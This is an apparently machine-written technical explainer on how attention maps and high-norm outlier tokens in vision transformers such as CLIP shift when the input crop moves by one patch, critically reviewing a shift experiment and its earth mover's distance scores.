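# Instability of Attention Patterns in Vision Transformers Under Small Shifts of the Input

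## How a vision transformer turns an image into attention maps

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Researchers often draw its attention weights as a heat map over the image to judge which patches mattered. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) moved the crop window on their test images by one patch. The brightest spots on the maps tended to jump elsewhere, although almost everything in the frame stayed the same.

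If a dog's ear moves over by one cell in the frame, one would expect a bright spot on the ear in the attention map to move by one cell too, and nothing else in the map to change.

### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design, which cuts an image into square patches. For example, a color image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. In general, an image of height H and width W gives HW/P² patches of side P. Each patch in the example holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values, which the model multiplies by a learned matrix to get a vector called the patch token. In the Base size of the model, this vector also has 768 entries, by coincidence; in the Large size it has 1,024.

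The token does not yet record where its patch came from. Google Research's *Transformers for Image Recognition at Scale* describes transformers as "agnostic to the structure of the input elements", so without position information the model would treat the 196 patches as an unordered set. The model therefore learns a vector for each of the 196 slots in the grid, called a position embedding, and adds it to the token in that slot. These vectors contain no information about the image's layout when training starts, but by the end nearby slots have similar vectors. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left out the position embeddings, accuracy on a small-sample ImageNet test fell from about 64% to 61%. Swapping one kind of position embedding for another made almost no difference.

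Each position embedding is tied to a slot in the patch grid. If the crop window moves by one patch, the pixels of the dog's ear land in a neighboring slot, where the model adds a different vector to them. The ear's token therefore differs between the two crops even before the first layer.

The model then adds one more vector, the CLS token (short for "class"), to the front of the sequence, bringing it to 197 tokens. The CLS token doesn't correspond to any patch and starts out identical for every image. Its state after the last layer serves as a summary of the whole image and is the input to a classifier.

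These pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base size and 24 in the Large. Each layer has an attention block, where tokens exchange information, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network that processes every token separately with the same weights. Both blocks add their output to the token instead of replacing it:

$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'))$$

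Here LN is layer normalization, which rescales a vector before the block processes it. The additions accumulate over the layers, so a few token vectors can grow much longer than the rest. The MLP never mixes tokens, so information about the image can reach the CLS token only through attention. This is a large part of why attention weights look like a natural explanation of the output.

### What attention computes

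The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who built the transformer for translating text:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The model uses three learned matrices to compute three shorter vectors from each token, called the query, key and value. These vectors form the rows of Q, K and V, with one row per token, and d is the length of a key. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more weight the model gives the second token's value when it updates the first token.

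The model takes the dot product of the CLS token's query with each of the 197 keys, including the CLS token's own, and divides each result by √d. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives 197 positive weights that sum to one. The output for the CLS token is the weighted average of the 197 value vectors.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d. With d = 64, as in the Base model, scores of magnitude 8 or more would then be common without the division. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores make the softmax's gradients too small to learn from.

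The CLS token's attention weights must sum to one, so they cannot all be zero, and a patch can get more weight only if other tokens get less. If the weights were spread evenly, each token would get about half a percent.

A layer runs this computation several times in parallel, and each run, called a head, has its own matrices. The Base model has 12 heads per layer and the Large model has 16. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies them by one more matrix to restore the full vector length. Vaswani and colleagues saw individual heads in their text models perform clearly different tasks, and Ro and colleagues identify "semantic heads" in CLIP that attend strongly to meaningful objects.

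### Attention maps and feature maps

An attention map shows the CLS token's weights in one head of one layer, excluding the weight it gives itself, with the remaining 196 arranged on the 14 by 14 grid. A Base model produces 144 such maps per image (12 layers times 12 heads) and a Large model 384, so presenting a single map always means choosing one or combining several. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) follows a common convention and averages over the heads of the last layer. Ro and colleagues also use the last layer for CLIP, but they compare the two crops head by head before averaging.

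Dosovitskiy and colleagues made the early maps differently, using a method known as attention rollout. They averaged the heads within each layer and then multiplied the attention matrices of all layers together to account for the mixing of tokens across layers. This mixing also affects what the simpler maps show. By the last of 12 layers, a patch token has been through 11 rounds of mixing with every other token, so it no longer represents only its own 16 by 16 pixels. A large weight on the token in row 3, column 5 means that its vector contributed a lot to the CLS token, which does not necessarily mean that the pixels in that position mattered much.

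The map also leaves out the value vectors. A large weight on a short value vector can contribute less to the output than a smaller weight on a long one.

Researchers still use attention maps despite these problems. Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported that their maps highlighted regions relevant to the classification, and six years later *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) uses attention from the CLS token to the patches "as a proxy for the model's explainability".

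A feature map looks much like an attention map, but each of its cells holds the norm of a patch token, which is the length of the token's vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Computing it involves no query or softmax. Baxevanakis and colleagues take the norms at the end of the last layer, before the final layer normalization, which would even out most of the differences between them.

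People easily confuse the attention map with the feature map because the two nearly coincide in some models. Baxevanakis and colleagues found this in the giant version of DINOv2, a widely used vision model from Meta. In the Large version, however, they found images where one patch dominated the attention map but was not unusual in the feature map. The shift experiment uses both kinds of map, with norms in its opening illustration and attention in its scores.

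### Outlier tokens, attention sinks and registers

An outlier token, or high-norm token, is a patch token whose norm is far above that of most others in the same model. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that most patch tokens in the giant DINOv2 model had norms below 100, while 2.37% had norms above 150. These high-norm tokens were mostly on plain background.

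The choice of cutoff is a judgment call. Ro and colleagues set it by hand for each model, from 60 for the smallest CLIP model they tested to 1,000 for the large version of DeiT3, a model trained on labels. In several of their tests, Baxevanakis and colleagues instead count the top 2% of norms as outliers. That rule is easier to apply across models, but it produces outliers in any model, even one whose norms are all about equal.

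An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires both heavy attention and a lack of useful information, so an informative patch, such as one on the dog's face, doesn't qualify even if it draws a lot of attention. A common explanation is based on the rule that each query's attention weights sum to one, so when no key matches the query well, the weight must still go to some token.

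The term and some of the thresholds come from language models. One threshold the survey cites requires a token to receive 1,000 times the average attention, summed over all queries. This is impossible with 197 tokens, because each token's attention weights sum to one, so the average total received is exactly one and the maximum is 197.

Outlier tokens and sinks often occur on the same patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found that the high norms appeared first and the heavy attention followed in the next layer. The two terms still refer to different quantities, as the DINOv2 example shows.

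A register is an extra token, tied to no patch, that takes over the role of outlier tokens. Darcet and colleagues added a few registers with learnable starting values to the input, trained the model with them, and discarded them at the output. The extreme norms disappeared from the patch tokens.

### The model families

The models in this literature share most of their architecture and differ mainly in how their developers trained them.

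To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. They trained an image network and a text network together so that the vectors of a true pair are close and those of a mismatched pair are far apart. The version names give the model size and patch width. CLIP-B/16 is the Base model described above. CLIP-L/14 is the Large model with 14-pixel patches, which make a 16 by 16 grid, and CLIP-L/14-336px takes images 336 pixels wide, for a grid of 24 by 24. OpenCLIP is a similar, open-source training method.

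SigLIP2 also learned from images and text. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) treat every image-text pairing in a batch as a separate yes-or-no question, train the model on captioning at the same time, and add self-supervised tasks for the last fifth of training. SigLIP2 has no CLS token, so a separate attention step at the end pools the patch tokens into one vector. Its attention maps therefore have to come from some other query, and they are less comparable with CLIP's maps than they appear.

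DINOv2 is self-supervised, meaning it learned from images alone. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) train a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the student's. The two networks receive different crops of the same image, and the student learns to match the teacher's CLS output. It also learns to match the teacher's output on patches that are hidden from the student. This training directly rewards a CLS output that stays the same when the crop changes, but it does not directly reward stable attention weights, which can change as long as the output does not.

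In *DeiT III*, Touvron, Cord and Jégou (2022) trained DeiT3, the simplest case, to predict the human-assigned labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into categories.

### Three things that can be unstable

"Instability under a small shift" can refer to the attention map, the set of outlier tokens, or the prediction, and evidence about one doesn't establish whether the others are stable.

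The attention map is unstable if the CLS token attends to different image content after the shift. Testing this requires lining up the two crops and comparing only the patches they share. Otherwise, a map that follows a dog perfectly would count as unstable because the dog has moved in the frame.

The set of outlier tokens is unstable if a patch with the same pixels in both crops has an extreme norm in one and an ordinary norm in the other. Where the outliers are also attention sinks, this will change the attention map too. But in a model like the Large DINOv2, where a token with an ordinary norm can receive heavy attention, the attention map could in principle change while the outliers stay where they are.

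A prediction is unstable if the model's answer changes after the input shifts slightly. CLIP usually classifies an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of short texts such as "A photo of a dog", one per category, and picking the closest. The image's vector can therefore change quite a bit before another text becomes the closest and the answer changes.

Attention could even shift substantially with little or no change in the image's vector. The CLS token receives a weighted average of value vectors, so if two patches have nearly the same value vector, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the average. This could plausibly happen with outlier tokens, which Darcet and colleagues found hold information about the whole image and relatively little about their own patch. Whether it does happen would have to be measured, and Ro and colleagues did not compare the model's predictions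 on the two crops.

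## The one-patch shift experiment on CLIP

Ro and colleagues tested whether a patch becomes an outlier token because of its own pixels or because of the rest of the crop. In their test, called the shifted context crop, they run the model on two overlapping crops of one image and compare the patches that appear in both. If a patch is an outlier because of its own pixels, it should be an outlier in both crops.

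Most of their paper is about sparse autoencoders, which break token vectors down into simpler features. The shift test doesn't depend on the autoencoders and requires no training.

### Two crops with the same patches

For a model with a grid of p by p patches and a shift of s patches, the procedure first resizes the image to p + s patches on a side. For CLIP-B/16 and a shift of one patch, that means 15 patches of 16 pixels, or 240 pixels, which is one patch more than the model accepts. The procedure then cuts two crops of 14 by 14 patches, one from the top-left corner and one from the bottom-right, so the second crop lies one patch further right and one patch further down.

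Since the shift is a whole number of patches, the patch boundaries fall on the same pixels in both crops. If a dog's ear fills the patch in row 5, column 8 of the top-left crop, the same pixels fill the patch in row 4, column 7 of the bottom-right crop. A half-patch shift would have split the ear across patches, so any change in attention could have come from the new patch contents.

The two crops share (p − s)² patches, and the test compares only those. With s = 1 this is most of the image:

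| Model | Patch grid | Resized image | Patches per crop | Shared patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 14 × 14 | 240 px | 196 | 169 (86%) |
| CLIP-L/14 | 16 × 16 | 238 px | 256 | 225 (88%) |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 24 × 24 | 350 px | 576 | 529 (92%) |

Each crop also has a strip of patches that the other lacks. In CLIP-B/16, these 27 patches form the top row and left column of one crop and the bottom row and right column of the other. The model still processes them, so they can influence the shared patches, but the test excludes the attention they receive.

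### Separating outlier attention from the rest

For each crop, the test uses the norm of every patch token and the attention weights from the CLS token to the patches in every head of the last layer. A patch counts as an outlier if its norm is above 60 for CLIP-B/16 or above 100 for the two Large models. In the giant DINOv2 model, Darcet and colleagues saw two separate peaks in the distribution of norms. When the peaks are this far apart, the exact cutoff shouldn't matter much.

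The test then splits each head's attention map in two. One part has the weights on the outliers and the other has the weights on all remaining shared patches. Each part is then rescaled to sum to one. If a(i) is the weight that a head gives to shared patch i, and O is the set of outliers in that crop, the outlier map is

$$a_{\text{out}}(i) = \frac{a(i)}{\sum_{k \in O} a(k)} \quad \text{for } i \in O, \qquad a_{\text{out}}(i) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

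The non-outlier map follows the same formula, with the patches outside O in place of those in O.

Suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to one outlier and 10% to another. Its outlier map then has 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second. A head that gave them 15% and 5% would have the same outlier map. The maps show how attention is distributed within each group of patches, but not how much attention each group gets in total.

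The outlier map usually has far fewer spots than the non-outlier map, so their scores are harder to compare directly. If outliers are about as common in CLIP as in the giant DINOv2, only about four of CLIP-B/16's 169 shared patches would be outliers.

### The earth mover's distance

Ro and colleagues then use the earth mover's distance (EMD) to measure how far each map moved between the crops. Comparing the maps cell by cell would not work well, because moving a bright spot by one patch would count as much as moving it by ten. Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas introduced EMD in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval* (2000) to find images with similar colors and textures.

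Rubner and colleagues describe one distribution as piles of earth and the other as holes in the same space. The EMD is the least work needed to fill the holes, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. Let d(i, j) be the distance between patches i and j, and let f(i, j) be the weight moved from i to j. Then

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{f} \frac{\sum_{i,j} f(i,j)\, d(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} f(i,j)}$$

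No patch can send more weight than it has in the first map or receive more than it has in the second, and the plan must move as much weight as these limits allow. Without rescaling, if the outliers had a total weight of 0.4 in one crop and 0.2 in the other, the plan would move only 0.2 and leave out the surplus. Rescaling makes both maps sum to one, so the plan moves all the weight, the denominator is one, and the EMD is the average distance that the weight travels.

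Distances are in patch widths. The test aligns the crops before measuring, so a bright spot that stays on the dog's ear has a distance of zero.

Suppose that a head's outlier map has 0.7 of its weight in column 2 and 0.3 in column 9 of the same row. In the other crop, the outlier in column 9 is gone and a new one has appeared in column 4. The plan that moves weight the least keeps the 0.7 in place and moves the 0.3 by five columns, so the EMD is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The score would be almost the same if both outliers stayed where they were and their weights changed from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5, because 0.2 of the weight would move seven columns, giving an EMD of 1.4. A high score can thus mean either that the outliers moved or that the weights on the same outliers changed.

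The test computes the EMD for each head before averaging over the layer. If one head's attention moved left and another's moved right by the same amount, averaging the maps first could hide both movements.

### Results on three CLIP models

Ro and colleagues ran the one-patch shift test on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. The ± values are presumably standard deviations across images.

| Model | Heads | EMD, non-outlier | EMD, outlier |
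|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | all 12 | 2.50 ± 0.59 | 5.39 ± 1.54 |
| CLIP-B/16 | H11 only | 1.37 ± 0.28 | 5.42 ± 1.52 |
| CLIP-L/14 | all 16 | 1.33 ± 1.20 | 4.41 ± 3.35 |
| CLIP-L/14 | H4 only | 0.80 ± 0.41 | 4.40 ± 3.33 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | all 16 | 1.49 ± 1.40 | 5.18 ± 4.17 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | H4 only | 0.90 ± 0.47 | 5.16 ± 4.21 |

In CLIP-B/16, the attention on outliers moved by 5.4 patch widths on average, in a shared area only 13 patches wide. The rest of the attention moved by 2.5. The ratio is about 2.2 in CLIP-B/16, 3.3 in CLIP-L/14 and 3.5 in CLIP-L/14-336px. It is higher in the Large models because the rest of their attention is steadier, even though their outlier scores are slightly lower than CLIP-B/16's.

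The scores don't fit well with the explanation that outliers stay at fixed positions in the frame, say the third patch of the second row, while the image slides underneath them. An outlier that kept its position would end up one patch across and one patch down from its old image content, a distance of about 1.4 patches in a straight line, or 2 counted along rows and columns. The average outlier moved two to four times as far.

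The non-outlier scores are also nonzero. They would be zero if the model's attention followed the image content perfectly, so the ordinary attention depends to some extent on the frame too.

The scores vary widely between images, especially in the Large models. In CLIP-L/14, the outlier score has a mean of 4.41 and a standard deviation of 3.35. Since an EMD can't be negative, this suggests that the outliers barely moved in some images and moved by eight or more patches in others. In CLIP-B/16, the standard deviation is much smaller relative to the mean, so a substantial jump seems to be normal there. The averages themselves have little uncertainty. With 1,000 images, a standard deviation of 3.35 gives a standard error of about 0.1, far smaller than the gap of 3.1 between the two CLIP-L/14 scores.

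### The "semantic" heads

An average over all heads might mislead if most heads had little to do with recognizing objects. Ro and colleagues therefore also report results for one head per model that they describe as semantic: H11 in CLIP-B/16 and H4 in the two Large models.

These heads come from *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025), which labeled the heads in the last four layers of six CLIP-type models. For each head, an existing algorithm found five short texts that best match its output, and ChatGPT named what the texts have in common. Three language models then judged whether each text fit the label. All five texts fit the label "Animals" for H11 in the last layer of CLIP-B/16 and "Objects" for H4 in the last layer of CLIP-L/14. The labels thus describe what a head adds to the representation, which is related to where it attends but not the same.

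There is some evidence that such heads matter for the model's answers. When Madasu and colleagues switched off the ten most consistent heads in CLIP-B/16, including H11, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard test of sorting small photographs into ten categories, fell from 78% to 64%. Switching off the 16 most consistent heads in CLIP-L/14 lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. They did not test CLIP-L/14-336px, so the label for its H4 is carried over from CLIP-L/14. This looks reasonable because H4's non-outlier score is about 60% of the all-head average in both models.

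Ro and colleagues point out that the gap between outlier and non-outlier attention is wider in the semantic heads. The ratio rises from 2.2 to 4.0 in CLIP-B/16 and from around 3.4 to more than 5.5 in the Large models. The wider gap comes entirely from non-outlier attention. H11's non-outlier attention moved about half as far as the average head's, as expected of a head that follows animals, while its outlier score was about average.

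The outlier scores of the single heads match the all-head averages to within 0.03 in all three models. This may be because a token's norm doesn't depend on the head, so all heads in a layer have the same outliers. If each crop had just one outlier, the rescaling would give it a weight of one in every head, and every head would get the same score. The close match therefore suggests that the scores mostly reflect outliers changing places, rather than heads dividing their attention differently among the same outliers. It also means that we can learn very little about H11 or H4 in particular from the outlier score.

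### Larger shifts

To check that a one-patch shift is not a special case, Ro and colleagues repeated the test on CLIP-L/14-336px with shifts of up to six patches, averaging over all heads.

| Shift in patches | Shared patches | EMD, non-outlier | EMD, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 529 | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| 2 | 484 | 1.75 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 441 | 1.84 | 6.87 |
| 4 | 400 | 1.86 | 6.88 |
| 5 | 361 | 1.92 | 5.81 |
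| 6 | 324 | 1.96 | 5.53 |

The outlier score is at least 2.8 times the non-outlier score at every shift. The non-outlier score rises steadily as the shift grows. Ro and colleagues expected this, because a larger shift causes bigger changes in both the position embeddings and the surroundings of the shared patches.

Both scores grow much less than proportionally with the shift. A one-patch shift already produces three quarters of the highest outlier score in the series. A small shift seems to be enough to reshuffle the outliers, and a larger one doesn't seem to make the reshuffling much worse. If the outliers drifted gradually as the frame moved, a four-patch shift should move them much further than a one-patch shift.

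The outlier score falls beyond a shift of four patches. Ro and colleagues suggest that the smaller overlap gives the attention mechanism less context in which to form clear outliers. This seems inconsistent with the procedure, since the model always processes a complete crop of 576 patches and the overlap only determines which of them the test compares. A smaller overlap also leaves less room to move, which probably explains some of the drop. The overlap narrows from 23 patches at a shift of one to 18 at a shift of six, but its width shrinks by only 10% between shifts of four and six, while the score falls by 20%.

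The series changes the zoom as well as the shift. The procedure resizes the image to 25 patches a side for the smallest shift and 30 for the largest, so a dog appears 20% larger in the last pair of crops than in the first. Ro and colleagues used a one-patch shift in their main experiments because it leaves the largest area to compare.

### What Ro and colleagues conclude

Ro and colleagues conclude that whether a patch is an outlier depends strongly on its context and is not an intrinsic property of the patch. They say that even a subtle change around a patch can make other patches the outliers instead and substantially alter the attention pattern. They found the same gap in the Base versions of DINOv2, DeiT3 and SigLIP2.

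The negative half of this conclusion has good support. If a patch's pixels alone decided whether it became an outlier, the outliers would be on the same image content in both crops, and any movement would have to come from heads reweighting them. Such reweighting is very unlikely, because the outlier scores of 4.4 to 5.4 barely differ between heads.

Pixels can still matter. Darcet and colleagues found that outliers tend to appear on patches that closely resemble their neighbors. A clear sky might contain 60 such patches, all about equally suitable. A patch's appearance could then make it a candidate, while something else determines which candidates become outliers in a given crop.

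It is less clear what that something else is. "Context" suggests the surrounding image content, which the shift changes by swapping the strip of patches along the edges. But the shift also gives every shared patch a different position embedding. An outlier could jump because a strip of grass left the frame, or because the patch of sky it was on moved from row 5 to row 4. Kumar and Jain (2026) point out the same ambiguity in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, where they compare patch-aligned crops by measuring changes in DINOv2's patch tokens.

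## What the shift scores mean and what the test leaves open

CLIP-B/16's outlier attention moved 5.39 patch widths on average, but Ro and colleagues compare this only with the score for the rest of the attention. The geometry of the patch grid gives better reference points, which are simple to calculate but don't appear in the paper.

### Staying, sliding or landing at random

Suppose that each crop has a single outlier. The EMD is then the straight-line distance between the outlier's places in the two aligned crops.

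The distance is zero if the outlier stays with the image content and s√2 if it stays fixed in the frame, which is about 1.4 patches for a one-patch shift. Several outliers that stay fixed in the frame get the same score as one, provided they remain in the shared area and keep their relative weights, because they all move together.

Some attention sinks do stay fixed to the frame. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot control model that uses SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP2. A few of SigLIP's position embeddings had abnormally large norms. The one for slot (12, 1) had a norm of 313, against an average of 22, and that slot alone took up to 29% of the attention to one of the robot's cameras. A sink like this would score about 1.4 in the shift test.

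The remaining possibility is that the outlier lands anywhere in the shared area at random. In MathWorks' *How Far Apart Are Two Random Points in a Square?* (2017), a simulation of a million pairs of points gave an average distance of 0.5214 times the side of the square. The shared area is p − s patches wide, so the random value differs between models:

| Model | Sticks to content | Sticks to frame | Lands at random | Measured | Measured as share of random |
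|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 0 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 5.39 | 80% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 0 | 1.4 | 7.8 | 4.41 | 56% |
| CLIP-L/14-336px | 0 | 1.4 | 12.0 | 5.18 | 43% |

CLIP-B/16 and CLIP-L/14-336px are about equally unstable by raw score, but CLIP-B/16 is much less stable relative to random landing. When Ro and colleagues score individual learned features, they divide the EMD by the diagonal of the shared area because raw values from grids of different sizes aren't comparable. They don't apply this correction to the attention scores.

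The same reference points help with the larger shifts, which Ro and colleagues tested on CLIP-L/14-336px:

| Shift in patches | Sticks to frame | Lands at random | Measured | Measured as share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 12.0 | 5.18 | 43% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 11.5 | 6.75 | 59% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.9 | 6.87 | 63% |
| 4 | 5.7 | 10.4 | 6.88 | 66% |
| 5 | 7.1 | 9.9 | 5.81 | 59% |
| 6 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 5.53 | 59% |

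For shifts of two patches or more, the measured score stays at around 60% of the random value. The reshuffling therefore looks nearly complete after a shift of two patches, although the attention never lands quite at random.

### Why several outliers lower the random value

The percentages above understate the reshuffling if crops usually have more than one outlier. With two equally weighted outliers per crop, the old places can be paired with the new ones in two ways, and the EMD uses the pairing with the shorter total distance. If the outliers landed at random, the average EMD would then be about 0.44 times the side of the shared area, down from 0.52 with one outlier.

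With more outliers, there are more possible pairings and the distances between paired outliers are shorter. *Fluctuations of the quadratic matching cost on the flat torus* (2026) recounts a 1984 theorem of Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády about two sets of n random points in a square. When the points are paired to minimize the total distance, the average distance shrinks roughly like √(log n / n). This rule is for large n, and at n = 1 it wrongly gives a distance of zero. Shen, Zhai and Ouyang (2024), in *Expected Bipartite Matching Distance in A D-dimensional $L^p$ Space*, studied the same problem to estimate how far taxis drive to reach their passengers. They warn that formulas of this kind give only bounds when there are few points.

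So the number of outliers matters for reading the scores. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found about two or three tokens with extreme norms per image, in an analysis mainly of CLIP-L/14. Two outliers landing at random in that model would give a score of about 6.6, still well above the measured 4.41, so some of its outliers probably stay in place or move only a short distance.

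CLIP-B/16's outliers may be landing almost at random. Two outliers landing at random would give a score of about 5.7, close to the measured 5.39. The spread of the scores also suggests that images have several outliers. If every image had just one and it landed at random, the standard deviation would be about 3.2 patches, but the reported figure is 1.54.

Picking patches at random is a crude baseline, though, because not every patch can become an outlier. Lu and colleagues masked the strongest sink in CLIP-L/14 and saw another patch take its place. They then masked each new sink as well, which gave them a ranked list of potential sinks for each image. A better baseline would pick patches at random from such a list. If the whole list lies in one corner of the sky, even a complete reshuffling would give a low score.

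Ro and colleagues don't report outlier counts or a random baseline in the paper or its supplement, or say how they handled images where one crop had no outlier in the shared area. That crop's outlier map would be zero everywhere, so rescaling it would mean dividing by zero. In CLIP-L/14, 12% of each crop's patches lie outside the shared area. If each crop had one outlier in a random place, at least one of the two maps would be empty for 23% of images. With two outliers per crop, it would be about 3%. Leaving these images out would be reasonable, but counting them as zero would lower the average and could explain part of the wide spread in the Large models' scores.

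### A few points against many

The gap between the outlier and non-outlier scores is hard to interpret because the EMD is naturally higher for a map with weight on a few isolated points than for one with weight nearly everywhere.

The EMD can be low even when the attention on every patch changes. If the shared patches were colored like a chessboard, all the attention could be spread evenly over the black squares in one crop and over the white squares in the other. No patch would keep any of its attention, but the EMD would be only about one patch, because each black square has a white one next to it. By comparison, a single outlier that landed at random would score 6.8 in CLIP-B/16.

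A low non-outlier score is therefore weak evidence that ordinary attention follows the image content. CLIP-L/14 scores 1.33, close to the 1.4 of a map that stays fixed in the frame. The larger shifts are evidence against a fixed map, at least for CLIP-L/14-336px. Its non-outlier score rises only from 1.49 to 1.96 as the shift grows from one patch to six, whereas the score of a compact bright spot fixed in the frame would rise from 1.4 to 8.5.

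The √(log n / n) rule gives a rough idea of how much of the gap could come from the number of patches in each group alone. If three outliers and 222 other patches in CLIP-L/14 were all reshuffled completely, the rule would predict an outlier score about 3.9 times the non-outlier score, more than the measured ratio of 3.3. But ordinary attention isn't spread evenly. If most of it were on 30 patches, the predicted ratio would be only 1.8. Since the rule is also unreliable for three points, the measured ratio can't settle whether outliers are less stable than other patches that attract attention.

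A control with equally few points could show whether instability is specific to outliers. For each crop with k outliers, one would take the k non-outlier patches that get the most attention, rescale their weights to sum to one, and compute the EMD in the same way. Instability would be specific to outliers if these patches stayed on the dog's face and scored near zero, whereas scores of about four would mean that high-attention patches are unstable in general. Patches with nearly equal attention could swap places in the ranking, so one should also run the control with a slightly larger k.

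None of this affects the finding that the outliers themselves move.

### How much attention moved

Because the rescaling hides how much attention the outliers get in total, the outlier score can miss a large change. If an outlier stays on the same piece of sky but its share of the attention falls from 40% to 4%, the outlier EMD is zero.

The share of attention that goes to abnormal background tokens varies widely between models. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* measured how much of the CLS token's last-layer attention went to the ones it tracked, and found 28.6% in the Large version of DINOv2, 9.3% in the giant version, and 0.9% in the Large version of OpenCLIP. The 28.6% is high partly because the tokens tracked in that model were, by definition, background patches that got more attention than any patch of the object. Still, 0.9% is only about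 twice what one patch would get if attention were spread evenly.

If the outliers have the same share w in both crops, the EMD of the whole map can't exceed

$$w \cdot \mathrm{EMD}_{\text{out}} + (1-w) \cdot \mathrm{EMD}_{\text{non}}.$$

With CLIP-L/14's scores and a share of 0.9%, this limit is 1.36, of which the outliers contribute 0.04. With a share of 28.6%, the limit is 2.21 and the outliers contribute more than half. The claim that reassigned outliers "substantially alter the model's attention patterns" could hold at the higher share but hardly at the lower one. Ro and colleagues don't report the share for their CLIP models, so it is unclear which figure is closer. The middle layers could also differ from the last one. Lu and colleagues found that sinks received a large proportion of all attention in layers 11 to 13 of CLIP-L/14.

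Reporting two more numbers for each model would fix this: the outliers' share of attention in each crop, and the EMD of the whole map without the split.

### Separating position from surroundings

The test doesn't support Ro and colleagues' claim about subtle changes in neighboring patches, because most patches keep the same neighbors. In CLIP-B/16, the inner 11 by 11 of the 13 by 13 shared patches (72%) have the same eight neighbors in both crops. The share is 75% for CLIP-L/14 and 83% for CLIP-L/14-336px.

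For these patches, the shift changes only the position embedding and the strip at the edge of the crop, which may be far from the patch. The test always changes both at once.

A different experiment could vary position alone. A vision transformer can process any number of patch tokens, so one could leave out the strip and run CLIP-B/16 twice on just the 169 shared patches, once with their position embeddings from the top-left crop and once with those from the bottom-right crop. The pixels and the surroundings would be identical in both runs. CLIP's standard training doesn't leave out patches, so it would be important to check first that the usual outliers still appear without the strip.

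One could vary the surroundings alone by keeping the top-left crop in place and replacing only the pixels of its 27 strip patches, so that every shared patch keeps its position embedding. The new pixels could come from another photograph or, to look less out of place, from a mirror image of the adjacent patches. Testing the claim about neighbors would also require comparing the effect of altering one patch right beside an outlier with that of altering one patch far from it.

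The two effects may not add up to the original score. A one-patch shift already produces most of the movement seen at any shift, so either change alone might cause a nearly complete reshuffling. In that case, both experiments would give scores of around five in CLIP-B/16, which would suggest that the choice of outlier is so sensitive that almost any change can alter it. If only the first experiment gave a high score, the position embeddings would be the cause, and the word "context" in the paper's conclusion would be misleading.

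The robot model mentioned earlier comes close to a test of position alone. Its developers replaced the long position embeddings with averages and left the images unchanged. But they also added registers to take over the attention, so the effects of the two changes are hard to tell apart.

### One head and the average of all heads

If each crop has just one outlier, that is enough to explain why the heads' outlier scores match. With two or three outliers, different heads could still favor different ones.

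This rarely happens, probably because the outliers are almost identical. *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compared CLIP's abnormal tokens across positions, layers and images and found cosine similarities above 0.98, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. A head computes its keys from the tokens, so similar tokens have similar keys and get similar weights. With two outliers, the rescaled map in every head would then be close to one half on each, and the score would depend almost entirely on where the outliers are.

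This explanation is not conclusive, because two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.98 still differ by a fifth of that length, and the softmax can turn a small difference between keys into a larger one between weights. But the close match between the scores suggests that such differences are small or cancel out.

Ordinary patches have varied keys, so the attention they receive depends much more on the head. The same paper found that some heads of the Base model, such as the 11th head in the 6th layer, are consistently better than others at distinguishing patches with different content. A head that gives animal patches much higher attention scores than other patches will keep most of its weight on the dog after the shift, but if a head gives many patches similar scores, a small change can move its weight a long way. Such similar scores would explain H11's low non-outlier score.

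People usually look at a map averaged over heads, and the EMD between two such maps is never higher than the average of the heads' separate EMDs. For ordinary attention, some of the heads' movements probably cancel out, so the averaged map should move by less than 2.50 patches in CLIP-B/16. Averaging would reduce the outliers' contribution very little, because they jump to the same places in every head.

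### Other ways to compare two maps

Researchers also use other measures of how much a map has changed. Cosine similarity treats each map as a list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. KL divergence adds up p·ln(p/q) over all patches, where p and q are a patch's weights in the two maps, and is zero for identical maps. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the patches from highest to lowest weight, and top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-weighted patches that the maps have in common.

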